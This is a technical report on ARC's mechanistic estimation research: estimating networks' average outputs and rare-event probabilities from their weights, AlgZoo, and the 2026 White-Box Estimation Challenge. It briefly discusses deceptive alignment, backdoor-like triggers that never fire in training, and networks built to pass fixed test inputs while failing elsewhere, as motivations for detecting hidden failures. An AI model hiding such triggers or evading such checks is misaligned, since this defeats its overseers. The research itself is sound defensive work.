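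According to Hilton, the strongest versions of the principle require a mechanistic estimator to do as well as any sampling method, not just simple sampling. One can treat importance sampling as ordinary sampling of a slightly different quantity, so the same conjecture can cover it. Wu and colleagues describe the conjecture this broadly, as a claim about any estimation procedure.

ARC has considered applying the MSP to computer programs in general, limited to a million steps so that they always stop. A single estimator for these programs would solve the MSP for every architecture, since a program can do whatever a network does. In one version, the programs are random and the estimator gets no advice. Every program has some chance of being drawn, so with enough time the estimator has to get all of them right. It would presumably have to search for structure on its own, which ARC acknowledges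 is a bold expectation.

### What an explanation might contain

The MSP treats $\pi$ as a string of bits and doesn't specify its format. ARC's best guess is that $\pi$ should be some kind of compressed description of the network. If structure makes a network's average output differ from an estimator's prediction, understanding that structure should also allow a shorter description of the network.

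This suggests a way to prove the principle. ARC would first find an estimator that works without advice on any program that cannot be compressed efficiently. ARC hopes that a method that works on random programs will also work on all of these. For a compressible program, $\pi$ would be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the original and then runs it. The estimator would check $\pi$ and analyze it in place of the original.

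The shortest description is not always useful. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned to play games without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce the network exactly, but only by repeating all of its training. Winer suggests that the right advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

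Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked and says that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of this type. The parts of the MSP about explanations were therefore much less developed in 2026 than the work on estimators for random problems, which need no explanation.

### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

The first case ARC solved involves random half-spaces. Let $v_1,\dots,v_k$ be random directions in $n$-dimensional space, each of which divides the space into two halves. The problem is to estimate the probability that a random point $x$ lies on the positive side of all $k$ dividing planes. This is also the probability that all $k$ neurons are active in a random one-layer ReLU network.

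Presuming independence gives $2^{-k}$, but the true answer depends on the angles between the directions. For two directions 60 degrees apart, it is $1/3$ rather than $1/4$.

ARC's method approximates the problem with polynomials. Let $h_1(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is on the positive side of the first plane and 0 otherwise. If the coordinates of $x$ are standard normal, the best approximation to $h_1$ by a linear function is

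$$\frac12+\frac{v_1\cdot x}{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $\pi$ is the usual number. Multiplying this by $h_2(x)$ and taking the average gives

$$\frac14+\frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{2\pi}.$$

At 60 degrees, $v_1\cdot v_2=1/2$ and the estimate is 0.330, close to the true value of 0.333. A cubic polynomial would come closer.

With more than two directions, the algorithm works through them one at a time:

1. Start with the constant function 1.
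2. Multiply the current polynomial by the next $h_t$.
3. Replace the product with the polynomial of degree at most $d$ that has the smallest average squared error.
4. After the last direction, calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

The degree $d$ is the largest whole number for which $n^d\le 1/\varepsilon^2$. In 100 dimensions, with a budget equivalent to a million samples, the algorithm uses cubic polynomials. Higher-degree polynomials would be more accurate but have too many coefficients.

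The difficult part was making step 3 fast enough. An ordinary regression would take time proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, or about $10^{12}$ steps for that budget, while sampling takes only as long as checking about $10^6$ points. ARC reduced the regression time to roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ by using Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another on normally distributed inputs.

Hilton reported a proof that, as the budget grows, the method's error falls at least as fast as sampling's, and an experiment in which it fell slightly faster. The experiment counted one term of the polynomial as one sample, although a term takes more compute, so it shows how the methods scale but not which is more accurate at a given budget.

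ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the approach to other problems in which the output is a product of many random factors:

$$M(c,x)=F(c_1,x)\,F(c_2,x)\cdots F(c_k,x).$$

The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. Only the final average matters, so the algorithm can discard the parts of the partial product that are unlikely to affect it. ARC can calculate which parts those are because it knows the distribution the remaining factors come from. Identifying them is a linear algebra problem that ARC can solve quickly when the factors have enough symmetry.

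One application is counting the solutions of random logical formulas. Each factor is 1 if a random assignment of true and false satisfies a particular three-variable clause and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only if the assignment satisfies the whole formula. As with the half-spaces, ARC's two algorithms for this problem roughly match or outperform sampling, apart from logarithmic factors.

The results for matrix permanents are weaker than they first appeared. In 2025 ARC listed random matrices with entries of 1 and $-1$ among the problems it had solved. It later pointed out that this case is trivial, because the products that add up to the permanent are uncorrelated with each other. An estimator can calculate some of them and count the rest as zero, as with the Liouville function. When the entries are 0 and 1, products that share entries are correlated, and ARC's method was still well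 behind sampling in 2026.

Counting solutions and estimating permanents are standard problems in computer science, so these algorithms may interest people unfamiliar with ARC. But ARC compared them with simple random sampling, which is not necessarily the best existing method. They also test only the estimator part of the full plan, because nothing in these problems comes from training and $\pi$ is therefore empty. The same is true of wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights, for which ARC published an algorithm and proof in 2026.

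Even slight variants of the half-space problem remained open in 2025. ARC had no general solution when the directions come from an arbitrary normal distribution, or when a learning algorithm chooses them. In the second case, ARC didn't know whether the estimator would need an explanation.

### Training the second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network used a model with $n_0$ inputs, one very wide hidden layer of $n_1$ neurons and a single output. The first layer's weights $W$ are random, and only the second layer's weights $v$ are trained. In the MSP's terms, $W$ is the context and $v$ is the parameter $\theta$.

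ARC divided the problem into two tasks. The first is to find an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, matches sampling for every possible $v$. The second is to produce that explanation from a complete record of training, in time proportional to the length of the record.

ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here. With random weights, the higher-order cumulants it drops are usually small, but training could produce a $v$ that makes them the largest.

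ARC instead looked at $f(x)$, the number that the network calculates just before its final activation function. The estimator could calculate the average output from the cumulants of $f(x)$. A high-degree polynomial in the inputs approximates $f$ well, and the coefficients of its degree-$d$ terms form a $d$-dimensional grid of numbers, called a tensor. Each cumulant of $f$ is a sum over different ways of multiplying copies of these tensors together.

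The quadratic case is the easiest to write down. If $f(x)=x^TAx$ for a symmetric matrix $A$ and standard normal inputs, the $m$th cumulant is

$$2^{m-1}(m-1)!\,\text{tr}(A^m),$$

where $\text{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. Calculating it means multiplying $m$ copies of $A$. When $f$ also has terms of higher degree, there are many more ways to connect the tensors, and the sum becomes infinite.

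ARC's solution is to put the tensors in $\pi$. They fit as long as the budget $1/\varepsilon^2$ is smaller than the number of hidden neurons, and ARC believes it can learn them during training. ARC still had to deal with the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to approximate it by brute force. For less extreme widths, ARC was looking for a way to recognize negligible terms early and skip them.

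This makes the idea of an explanation more concrete, since $\pi$ now contains facts about a trained network that the estimator uses. It was still only partial progress on a narrow case. ARC also suspected that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity, although the structure of typical trained networks might make it faster.

### AlgZoo

The MSP can also help researchers who want to understand networks for other reasons. Interpretability researchers usually look for explanations that people can understand, but they have trouble agreeing on how to score them. Under the MSP, an explanation's score is the accuracy of the estimate it makes possible with a given amount of computation.

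ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents tiny networks on which people can try this. They have 8 to 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent neural networks (RNNs) that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. An RNN reads its input one number at a time and uses the same weights at every step. The goal is to estimate, from the weights, how often such a network answers correctly on lists of random numbers.

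| Hidden neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into wedges and found the linear function that the network calculates in each one. The network makes mistakes only in a thin sliver where the two input numbers are almost equal. The size of the sliver gives an error rate of about 1 in $2\pi\times 2^{11}\approx 13{,}000$, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

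ARC also scored this explanation by surprise accounting. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights added 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four of the wedges added 4, and a close match between coefficients in two others added 22, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. It thought 40 bits plausibly met this standard, which is generally harder to meet than matching random sampling.

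The wedge method does not scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. For the 432-parameter network, it looked for neurons with recognizable functions. One tracks the largest number before the most recent one, and another tracks how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Others approximate the largest number with one position left out, which is the second-largest number in the list when the omitted position holds the largest.

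ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But it could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to neurons in the handmade one, and most of the neurons it hadn't explained had many strong connections. ARC also had no way to track the errors in its approximations, and although it had learned something about how the trained network works, it could not calculate the network's accuracy.

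Sampling is hard to beat even on the 432-parameter network. Running the network on ten thousand random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and takes about 30 million multiplications, well under a second on a laptop. ARC said that matching this would be a major research breakthrough. It posed the problem as a public challenge and suggested testing a method on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, so that one lucky estimate would not count as success.

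## 2026: Predicting the average output of random networks

In May 2026 Wu and colleagues published ARC's algorithm for wide multilayer perceptrons with random weights, along with proofs and experiments. The algorithm takes a network's weights and estimates the network's average output without running it on any inputs. If the network is wide enough for its depth, the algorithm needs less computation than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

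Each network has $n$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each, and $n$ outputs. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a standard way to initialize a ReLU network. The task is to estimate the average of each output over inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

The estimator has to compute each output's average over inputs from the weights of a particular network. Most theory about wide networks instead holds the input fixed and averages over the random weights, which doesn't help here because that average is zero for every output. In a particular network with one hidden layer, an output's average over inputs is typically about 0.8 above or below zero, and the output varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 1.2.

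### Carrying statistics through the layers

The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which ARC described for arithmetic circuits in 2022. It tracks the means, covariances and higher cumulants of each layer's values, up to order $K$.

A few orders are enough because of the central limit theorem. Before the activation function, each neuron's value is a weighted sum of $n$ numbers from the layer below, so in a wide random network it is close to normally distributed. A normal distribution's cumulants beyond the mean and covariance are zero. In the network, the third and higher cumulants measure the departure from normality, and they shrink as the network gets wider.

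The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. Multiply by the layer's weight matrix $W$. If the old means are $\mu$ and the old covariances are $\Sigma$, the new ones are $W\mu$ and $W\Sigma W^T$. Third cumulants need three copies of $W$, and so on.
3. Estimate how the activation function changes the cumulants.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, multiply by the last weight matrix and return the means.

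Step 2 is exact if its input cumulants are exact, so the errors come from step 3. There the algorithm writes the activation function $\phi$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which ARC had also used for half-spaces. Each neuron gets its own expansion, based on a normal distribution with that neuron's estimated mean and variance. The coefficient $a_0$ is the average value of $\phi$ under this distribution, $a_1$ is its average slope, and $a_k$ is the average of its $k$th derivative.

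If the values $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ of two neurons are jointly normal before the activation function, their covariance afterward is

$$\text{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,a_k^{(i)}a_k^{(j)}\,\text{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k.$$

A longer formula, based on diagrams from statistical physics, covers higher cumulants and values that are not quite normal.

In the first hidden layer of a ReLU network with $n=256$, each $Z_i$ has a variance of about 2, and two neurons typically have a covariance of about $\pm 0.125$. The average slope of ReLU is 1/2, since each neuron is active half the time. When the covariance is 0.125, the first term of the sum is therefore $0.125/4\approx 0.031$, and the second is about 0.0006, or 2% as large. The second term matters even less in a wider network, so for $K=2$ the algorithm keeps only the first.

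This shortcut fails when $i=j$, because the covariance is then the neuron's own variance, which stays near 2 however wide the network is. The first term gives a variance of 0.5 after the ReLU, while the true value is about 0.68. An estimator that made this error at every neuron could not improve with width.

### The details that made it accurate

The algorithm avoids this error by treating $\phi^2$ as a separate activation function. For a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 2, the average of ReLU is $1/\sqrt{\pi}\approx 0.564$ and the average of its square is 1. The variance of ReLU's output is therefore $1-1/\pi\approx 0.68$, computed without truncating an infinite sum. Wu and colleagues use the same idea, which they call power cumulants, wherever a neuron appears more than once in a higher cumulant.

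Another change is that when $K$ is odd, the algorithm also tracks one number that summarizes the cumulants of order $K+1$. With $K=1$, it tracks the means and the average variance of the layer. ARC's 2022 version of mean propagation tracked only the means. It got the next layer's means wrong because the average output of a ReLU also depends on the variance of its input.

When the researchers removed both changes, the squared error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. ARC writes that it found these details only because it had made beating sampling its goal. This is good evidence for the 2025 change of direction, because the six properties ARC wanted in 2022 concern an estimator's consistency, not its accuracy on a typical network.

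The remaining improvement saves time without changing the answer. The table of third cumulants for a layer of 256 neurons has $256^3$, or about 17 million, entries, and multiplying it by the weights takes time proportional to $n^4$. But the third cumulants that an activation function creates come mainly from products of covariances, so a few $n\times n$ matrices can represent the whole table. This "factorized" version runs faster by a factor of about $n$ when $K$ is 3 or more. However, its running time grows with the square of the depth, so it can be slower than the basic version in deep, narrow networks.

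### The theorem at one width

Sampling requires $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, each taking time proportional to $n^2$ because of the weight matrices, so the total time is of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

Cumulant propagation up to order $K$ has a squared error of order $1/n^K$. The estimator picks the smallest $K$ for which $1/n^K\le\varepsilon^2$. The basic version takes time of order $n^{K+1}$, which is never more than order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so it at least matches sampling. The factorized version takes time of order $n^K$. Since $K-1$ was not enough, $n^{K-1}$ is less than $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the running time is therefore at most of order

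$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

That is faster than sampling by a factor of $n$. This stronger result requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be no larger than about $1/n^2$.

For a width of 1,000 and a target error of 0.001, sampling takes $1{,}000^2\times 10^6=10^{12}$ steps and the new method takes $1{,}000\times 10^6=10^9$, ignoring constant factors. Including those factors reduces the advantage from a factor of 1,000 to about 360 for a network with four hidden layers. A million runs take about 10 trillion additions and multiplications, while tracking means and covariances, which is enough for this target, takes about 28 billion. This comparison slightly favors the new method, because the theorem allows the error to exceed 0.001 by an unspecified constant factor.

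The proof covers any fixed depth as the width grows, and it bounds the average error over random weights, not the error for every network. It assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The algorithm already handles other functions, and Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proof to them.

### Tests at realistic widths

A theorem about sufficiently wide networks doesn't guarantee anything about a particular width, so the researchers tested networks with 4 to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They measured the true averages with about 17 billion samples per network, which took far more computation than any of the estimates.

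The table shows approximately how much computation the factorized method needs at width 256 with four hidden layers. The last column expresses this as an equivalent number of runs of the same network.

| Maximum order $K$ | Additions and multiplications | Equivalent number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million | 2 |
| 2 | 480 million | 700 |
| 3 | 11 billion | 16,000 |
| 4 | 2 trillion | 3 million |

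A version that also tracks part of the next order takes about ten times as long at $K=4$. The best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of 10.

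The advantage depends heavily on depth. With two hidden layers, the factorized methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With eight, they started to fall behind at $K=4$. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements roughly agree. If they are right, doubling the depth multiplies the squared error by 16 at $K=4$, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. Narrow networks cause a similar problem, and tracking more cumulants in them can make the estimate worse.

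Results for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, were similar. For these functions, the program calculates the Hermite coefficients by evaluating a one-dimensional function at 100 points, a step the researchers concede is arguably not mechanistic. Whether it counts as mechanistic matters little in practice, but the question shows that ARC's informal definition of the term still has unclear cases.

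The method also looks better when measured by operation counts than by running time. Tables of cumulants are symmetric, so an efficient program would calculate each distinct entry once. ARC's program repeats the work, but the researchers subtracted the repeats from their counts. The program also spends most of its running time on a small share of the operations, which are written in slow Python code. When compared by running time on Nvidia B200 chips, the method still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers but often lost to it in deeper ones. Better code would probably remove much of the difference between the two measures, though nobody has yet shown how much.

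### Rare events

The paper also estimates tail probabilities, as ARC intended when it returned to simpler networks after its 2024 experiments on language models. The researchers replaced the last activation function with a step function that returns 1 when a neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the neuron's value exceeds 3.

The researchers used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, counting the thresholds as the last one, and tracked cumulants up to the third order. This took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that budget, sampling becomes worse than always guessing zero when the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million, the new method's typical error was under 30% of the true probability, while sampling's would be about 1,000%. The new method outperformed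 every alternative the researchers tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below sampling's 1-in-5,700 limit, beyond which no method did much better than guessing zero.

Most of the benefit comes from the third cumulant. Suppose the threshold is $t$ standard deviations above a neuron's mean, and let $s$ be the neuron's skewness, which is its third cumulant divided by the cube of its standard deviation. The expansion gives

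$$\Pr[\text{above threshold}]\approx 1-\Phi(t)+\frac{s}{6}\,(t^2-1)\,p(t),$$

where $1-\Phi(t)$ is the probability under a normal distribution and $p(t)$ is the standard normal density. At $t=4.5$, the normal distribution alone gives 3.4 in a million. A skewness of only 0.1 adds 5.1 in a million, which makes the estimate two and a half times as large.

With a skewness of $-0.1$, the same formula gives a probability of $-1.7$ in a million. ARC found the same defect in 2022, when cumulant propagation could return a negative estimate for a square. The corrections grow relative to the normal estimate as the threshold moves further out, which may be why the method eventually fails.

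In 2024, the methods closest to ARC's theory relied on measured activations, so they could not show whether deducing the statistics from the weights would help. One of the 2026 comparisons tested this. The researchers used samples to measure each neuron's mean, variance and third cumulant, then applied the same expansion at the last step. This worked better than fitting a normal distribution to the samples, but not as well as calculating the cumulants from the weights.

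These are mild examples of rare events, though. A few million samples would find most of the cases on which the method had an error under 30%. The event is just one neuron reaching an unusually high value, and no one designed the network to make the event hard to find or to make its causes look independent when they are not.

### Training a network on the estimate

The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it can serve as a training target, as ARC had hoped in 2024. ARC calls this mechanistic training. Its potential advantage is clearest when a rare failure carries a very large loss. If a failure happens on one input in a billion and carries a loss of a billion, it adds 1 to the average loss. A random sample of 100 million training inputs would have about a 90% chance of containing no such failure, and so would give ordinary training no signal about it. A good mechanistic estimate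 would include the failure's contribution to the average loss from the start, even if the failure never occurred during training.

Wu and colleagues tried mechanistic training on a much easier problem. A random "teacher" network had four hidden layers of 16 neurons, and they trained a "student" with four hidden layers of 8 neurons to give the same outputs. Distillation normally means running both networks on random inputs and reducing the difference between their answers. Here the researchers joined the two into one larger network, gave both halves the same input and propagated means and covariances through it. If $A$ is an output of the teacher and $B$ the matching output of the student, the average squared difference is

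$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2]=(\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2+\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B),$$

and the estimator supplies every term on the right.

Each student took 256 training steps. Ordinary training used batches of 36 inputs, which required about as much computation per step as the other method. The students learned something with both methods, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

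The method's guarantees apply only to random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Sampling gives a noisy estimate that is right on average, so its errors tend to cancel over many steps, whereas the mechanistic estimate has no noise but can be wrong in the same direction at every step. Training may make this bias worse by favoring weights for which the estimate is too low, so a larger experiment would have to check for this.

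### Why trained networks are harder

The algorithm drops higher cumulants, but training can make them important because it selects weights for their combined effect. A selected combination can matter a great deal even if it involves many neurons.

Suppose ten neurons each take the values $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, and any nine of them are independent, but the product of all ten is always $+1$. Every cumulant of two to nine different neurons in this group is zero, so an estimator that stops at the fourth order would treat the ten as independent. Such a relation is very unlikely in a wide random network, but a trained network's output could depend on one. Tracking every tenth-order cumulant is infeasible, since a layer of 256 neurons has about $4\times 10^{17}$ of them.

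The explanation $\pi$ would have to specify which of these relations the estimator should track. ARC imagines updating $\pi$ slightly after every training step, and compares this update to the inductive step of a proof. For ARC's purposes, the update would have to capture the structure behind a trigger even if the trigger never fired on any training input.

$\pi$ could instead describe a less uniform distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have come. For example, if training had made every row of a weight matrix a copy of one pattern plus random noise, $\pi$ would specify the pattern and the estimator would treat only the noise as random. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights, and the useful structure could then be in the result rather than in the weights.

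ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than non-recurrent ones, because reusing the same weights can produce interesting structure by chance. The 2026 paper leaves open whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

By December 2026 ARC had not published an extension of the algorithm to trained networks, and no other group appears to have published one. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano notes that measuring how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated math problems is easy, but that nobody can predict the rate by analyzing how the model works.

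The result is a limited test of ARC's plan. It shows that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling on a complicated, high-dimensional function, which was far from obvious beforehand. But random networks have not been trained, so they contain no learned behavior that could be hidden, and the problem leaves out what makes deceptive alignment difficult.

### Who could use it now

Few people outside alignment need the average output of an untrained network. The work is most likely to benefit researchers who study wide networks and engineers who need to know how uncertainty in an input affects a network's output. Engineers have used simpler versions of this calculation for decades. Wu and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and Brendan Frey published formulas for means and variances in 1999, and that Kirsten Fischer and others used covariance propagation in 2022 to train small networks to recognize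 handwritten digits. The new paper adds higher cumulants, an analysis of the errors and public code. Someone with a trained network could try the code, but would have to check the answer by sampling.

The method might also become useful where people can define the inputs and the loss exactly, as in board games, formal mathematics and simulated physics. The largest network in the paper's main four-layer comparison had about 330,000 weights. To be useful for a modern language model, the method would have to handle attention as well as ordinary layers, work on much deeper networks, learn the distribution of real prompts from examples, and produce $\pi$ automatically during training.

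## 2026: A public contest tests the stand-in problem

In May 2026, three weeks after announcing its algorithm for random networks, ARC invited the public to beat the algorithm in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions. Entrants wrote programs that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average value of its neurons. "White-box" refers to methods that use a network's internals, but entrants could use any method, including sampling.

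*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledged that ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper, and said ARC was very confident the methods could be improved. ARC also strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. A few months of entries can show which approach improves faster when people compete on accuracy alone, but not what the best possible algorithm is.

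### Accuracy within a budget

AIcrowd scored only the estimates for the last layer. It compared them with reference values from about a billion random inputs per network, and calculated

$$\text{score}=\text{MSE}\times\max\left(0.1,\ \frac{C}{B}\right),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $C$ is the computation the program used and $B$ is the budget. Lower scores are better. The 0.1 limits the reward for being cheap, so that a crude guess can't win by costing almost nothing. If a program went over budget on a network, AIcrowd replaced its estimates with zeros.

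The networks changed from round to round, as AIcrowd describes in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes for best scores | Prize for best algorithmic contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 68 billion | None | None |
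| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | \$40,000 | \$10,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion | \$80,000 | \$20,000 |

In every round, the budget allowed about 65,000 runs of the network. An entrant who used ordinary sampling gained nothing by using more than a tenth of it. In Phase 1, 65,000 runs gave a squared error of about $6.5\times10^{-7}$. With 6,500 runs, the error was ten times larger and the multiplier ten times smaller, so the score was the same. To do better, an entrant had to learn more from each run, reduce the computation each run needed, or avoid running the network.

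The score could not reflect whether a method was mechanistic, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" that a grading program could apply. ARC itself therefore judged the prize for algorithmic contributions. It wrote in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) that it was most interested in mechanistic methods, and less interested in heavy use of sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models.

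### A fixed set of directions

The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers, and its best entries appeared to be variants of ARC's third-order cumulant method combined with small learned networks. Phase 1 quadrupled the depth, and AIcrowd reported that the best methods in that phase instead "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

One leading method runs every network on the same 66,048 inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry of this kind. It relies on these networks having no constant terms, so that doubling the input doubles every neuron's value. The average output over normally distributed inputs therefore equals the average length of an input, about 16 in 256 dimensions, times the average output over all directions. The average length is known, so the method only has to estimate the average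 over directions.

The entry uses 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, together with their opposites, instead of random directions, which leave gaps in some places and cluster in others. Any two directions from different sets meet at nearly a right angle, about 86 or 94 degrees.

In two dimensions, the same construction gives the eight main points of the compass. The average of $x^4$ over the unit circle, where $x$ is the horizontal coordinate, is 3/8. Averaging over north, south, east and west gives 1/2, and averaging over the four diagonal directions gives 1/4, so averaging over all eight gives exactly 3/8. In 256 dimensions, the construction has 66,048 directions and gives the exact average of every polynomial up to degree five. A ReLU network is not a polynomial, so some error remains, but it is smaller than with random inputs.

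The entry's squared error was $2.4\times10^{-7}$, a little over a third of ordinary sampling's. Much of the remaining gain came from faster arithmetic. A known shortcut for multiplying matrices reduced the number of block multiplications from 32,768 to 16,807. In skye_nygaard's tests, this reduced the share of the budget used from 99% to 64% without changing the error.

This method uses the weights only to run the network. It relies on untested directions resembling the tested ones, which is the assumption that ARC's idea of a mechanistic estimate excludes. The assumption is harmless when estimating the average output of a random network, but in a search for rare failures, the fixed set of 66,048 inputs could miss them as easily as a random sample of the same size. Someone who knew the set could also build a network that behaves well on those inputs and badly elsewhere.

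### The same networks, with and without sampling

The participant jamesrahenry (2026) compiled the most complete public account of the Phase 1 methods, *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. The census describes two entries by a group called Team Puffi that allow a direct comparison. One builds on the fixed directions, and the other is mechanistic. The mechanistic entry had the best graded score that the census gives for any sampling-free entry.

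Team Puffi's method starts from ARC's method of tracking cumulants up to the third order. Adding the fourth order would take about 100 times the contest's entire compute budget, so the team instead rebuilt an approximation of the fourth-order cumulants at each layer from at most four patterns in how the covariances respond to change. On 30 new networks, the method's final squared error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order method, while using about 1/200 of the fourth-order method's compute.

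That substantially improves on ARC's algorithm, but the mechanistic entry's squared error on the same 30 networks was still 7.94 times that of the fixed directions.

The next table gives results on the contest's 50 public networks, in units of $10^{-7}$. Participants reported these scores from AIcrowd's grader in their write-ups, and they are not official final results.

| Phase 1 method | Squared error | Score |
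|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling at full budget | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard's fixed directions | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi's fixed directions with a correction | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Highest-ranked public entry, by ednacob | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The correction in Team Puffi's better entry is partly mechanistic. The program estimates the averages at the ninth layer from the weights and compares them with the averages from its fixed inputs. It then predicts how the difference will affect the last layer and subtracts three quarters of the predicted effect. The mechanistic estimate was too inaccurate to use alone, but correcting the sampler with it reduced the squared error by 17.6% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

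The highest-ranked entry remains unexplained because ednacob has not published the method. Another participant, kaileh57, proved that for infinitely wide networks with 32 layers, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can do more than about 0.02% better than the set described above. The top entry's error is about a fifth of Team Puffi's, so the entry may adapt to each network in some way, and jamesrahenry suspects that it weights the directions differently for each one. If so, it may use more of the network's structure than the other leading methods.

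Most competitors published nothing. According to the original version of jamesrahenry's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own. Nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. AIcrowd's statement is therefore better evidence than the write-ups of which methods led, though the write-ups show how some of them worked.

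Some entrants may also have optimized the score in ways unrelated to the problem. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to a submission that used varying amounts of computation on the public networks but identical amounts on all the hidden ones, which would be very unlikely by chance. Another participant disclosed a bug in the operation counter that roughly doubled the number of samples an entry could draw. Two entries with implausibly small errors disappeared from the public ranking when AIcrowd rescored it. AIcrowd's safeguard was to award the prizes only after running selected entries on new networks.

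### Why depth hurt the mechanistic methods

ARC's theorem covers networks of a fixed depth as the width grows, so it gives no guarantee for a network with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The contest showed that the methods do badly on such networks. In one participant's tests, the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

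Errors in the estimated means accumulate in a deep network. The scale of the random weights keeps signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through the layers, and a participant called hyojun_kwon found that it also keeps these errors from growing or shrinking. A small error at the third layer is still there at the thirtieth, along with the errors from every layer in between. Another participant, trim_qewas, estimated that 95% of the error at each step was carried over from the step before.

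Correcting a single step often doesn't help, because the errors partly cancel. When trim_qewas gave a tuned estimator the true variances at each layer but left its other approximations unchanged, the result was 8.5 times worse. An estimator with the true means and covariances at every layer would have scored about $0.55\times10^{-7}$, better than either of Team Puffi's entries. So even an estimator limited to means and covariances could have competed in Phase 1 if it had kept them accurate through 32 layers.

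A participant called pscamillo found that simply multiplying the final estimates of a covariance-based method by 0.992 reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. This matched ARC's third-order method with 1/500 of the compute. Two other participants arrived at nearly the same number, but nobody has derived it from the equations. ARC said it was less interested in improvements that come from tuning a constant. But a bias that is so similar across random networks presumably has a cause, and finding that cause would be a mechanistic result.

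Jamesrahenry also measured the depth at which sampling catches up with a basic mechanistic estimator that uses about as much compute as two runs per neuron in a layer. Sampling caught up before 24 layers at width 64, but the mechanistic estimator was still ahead at about 48 layers at width 1,024. With the Phase 1 shape, the two were roughly tied at equal compute, but this was only about 512 runs, less than 1% of the contest's budget. A sampler could use the rest of the budget to reduce its error, while the next more elaborate mechanistic estimator needed much more compute and was hardly more accurate.

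These results count against ARC's expectation for networks of this shape, but not against its theorem. They also identify a specific problem ARC has to solve before its methods can handle deep networks, even random ones.

### Wider and shallower networks

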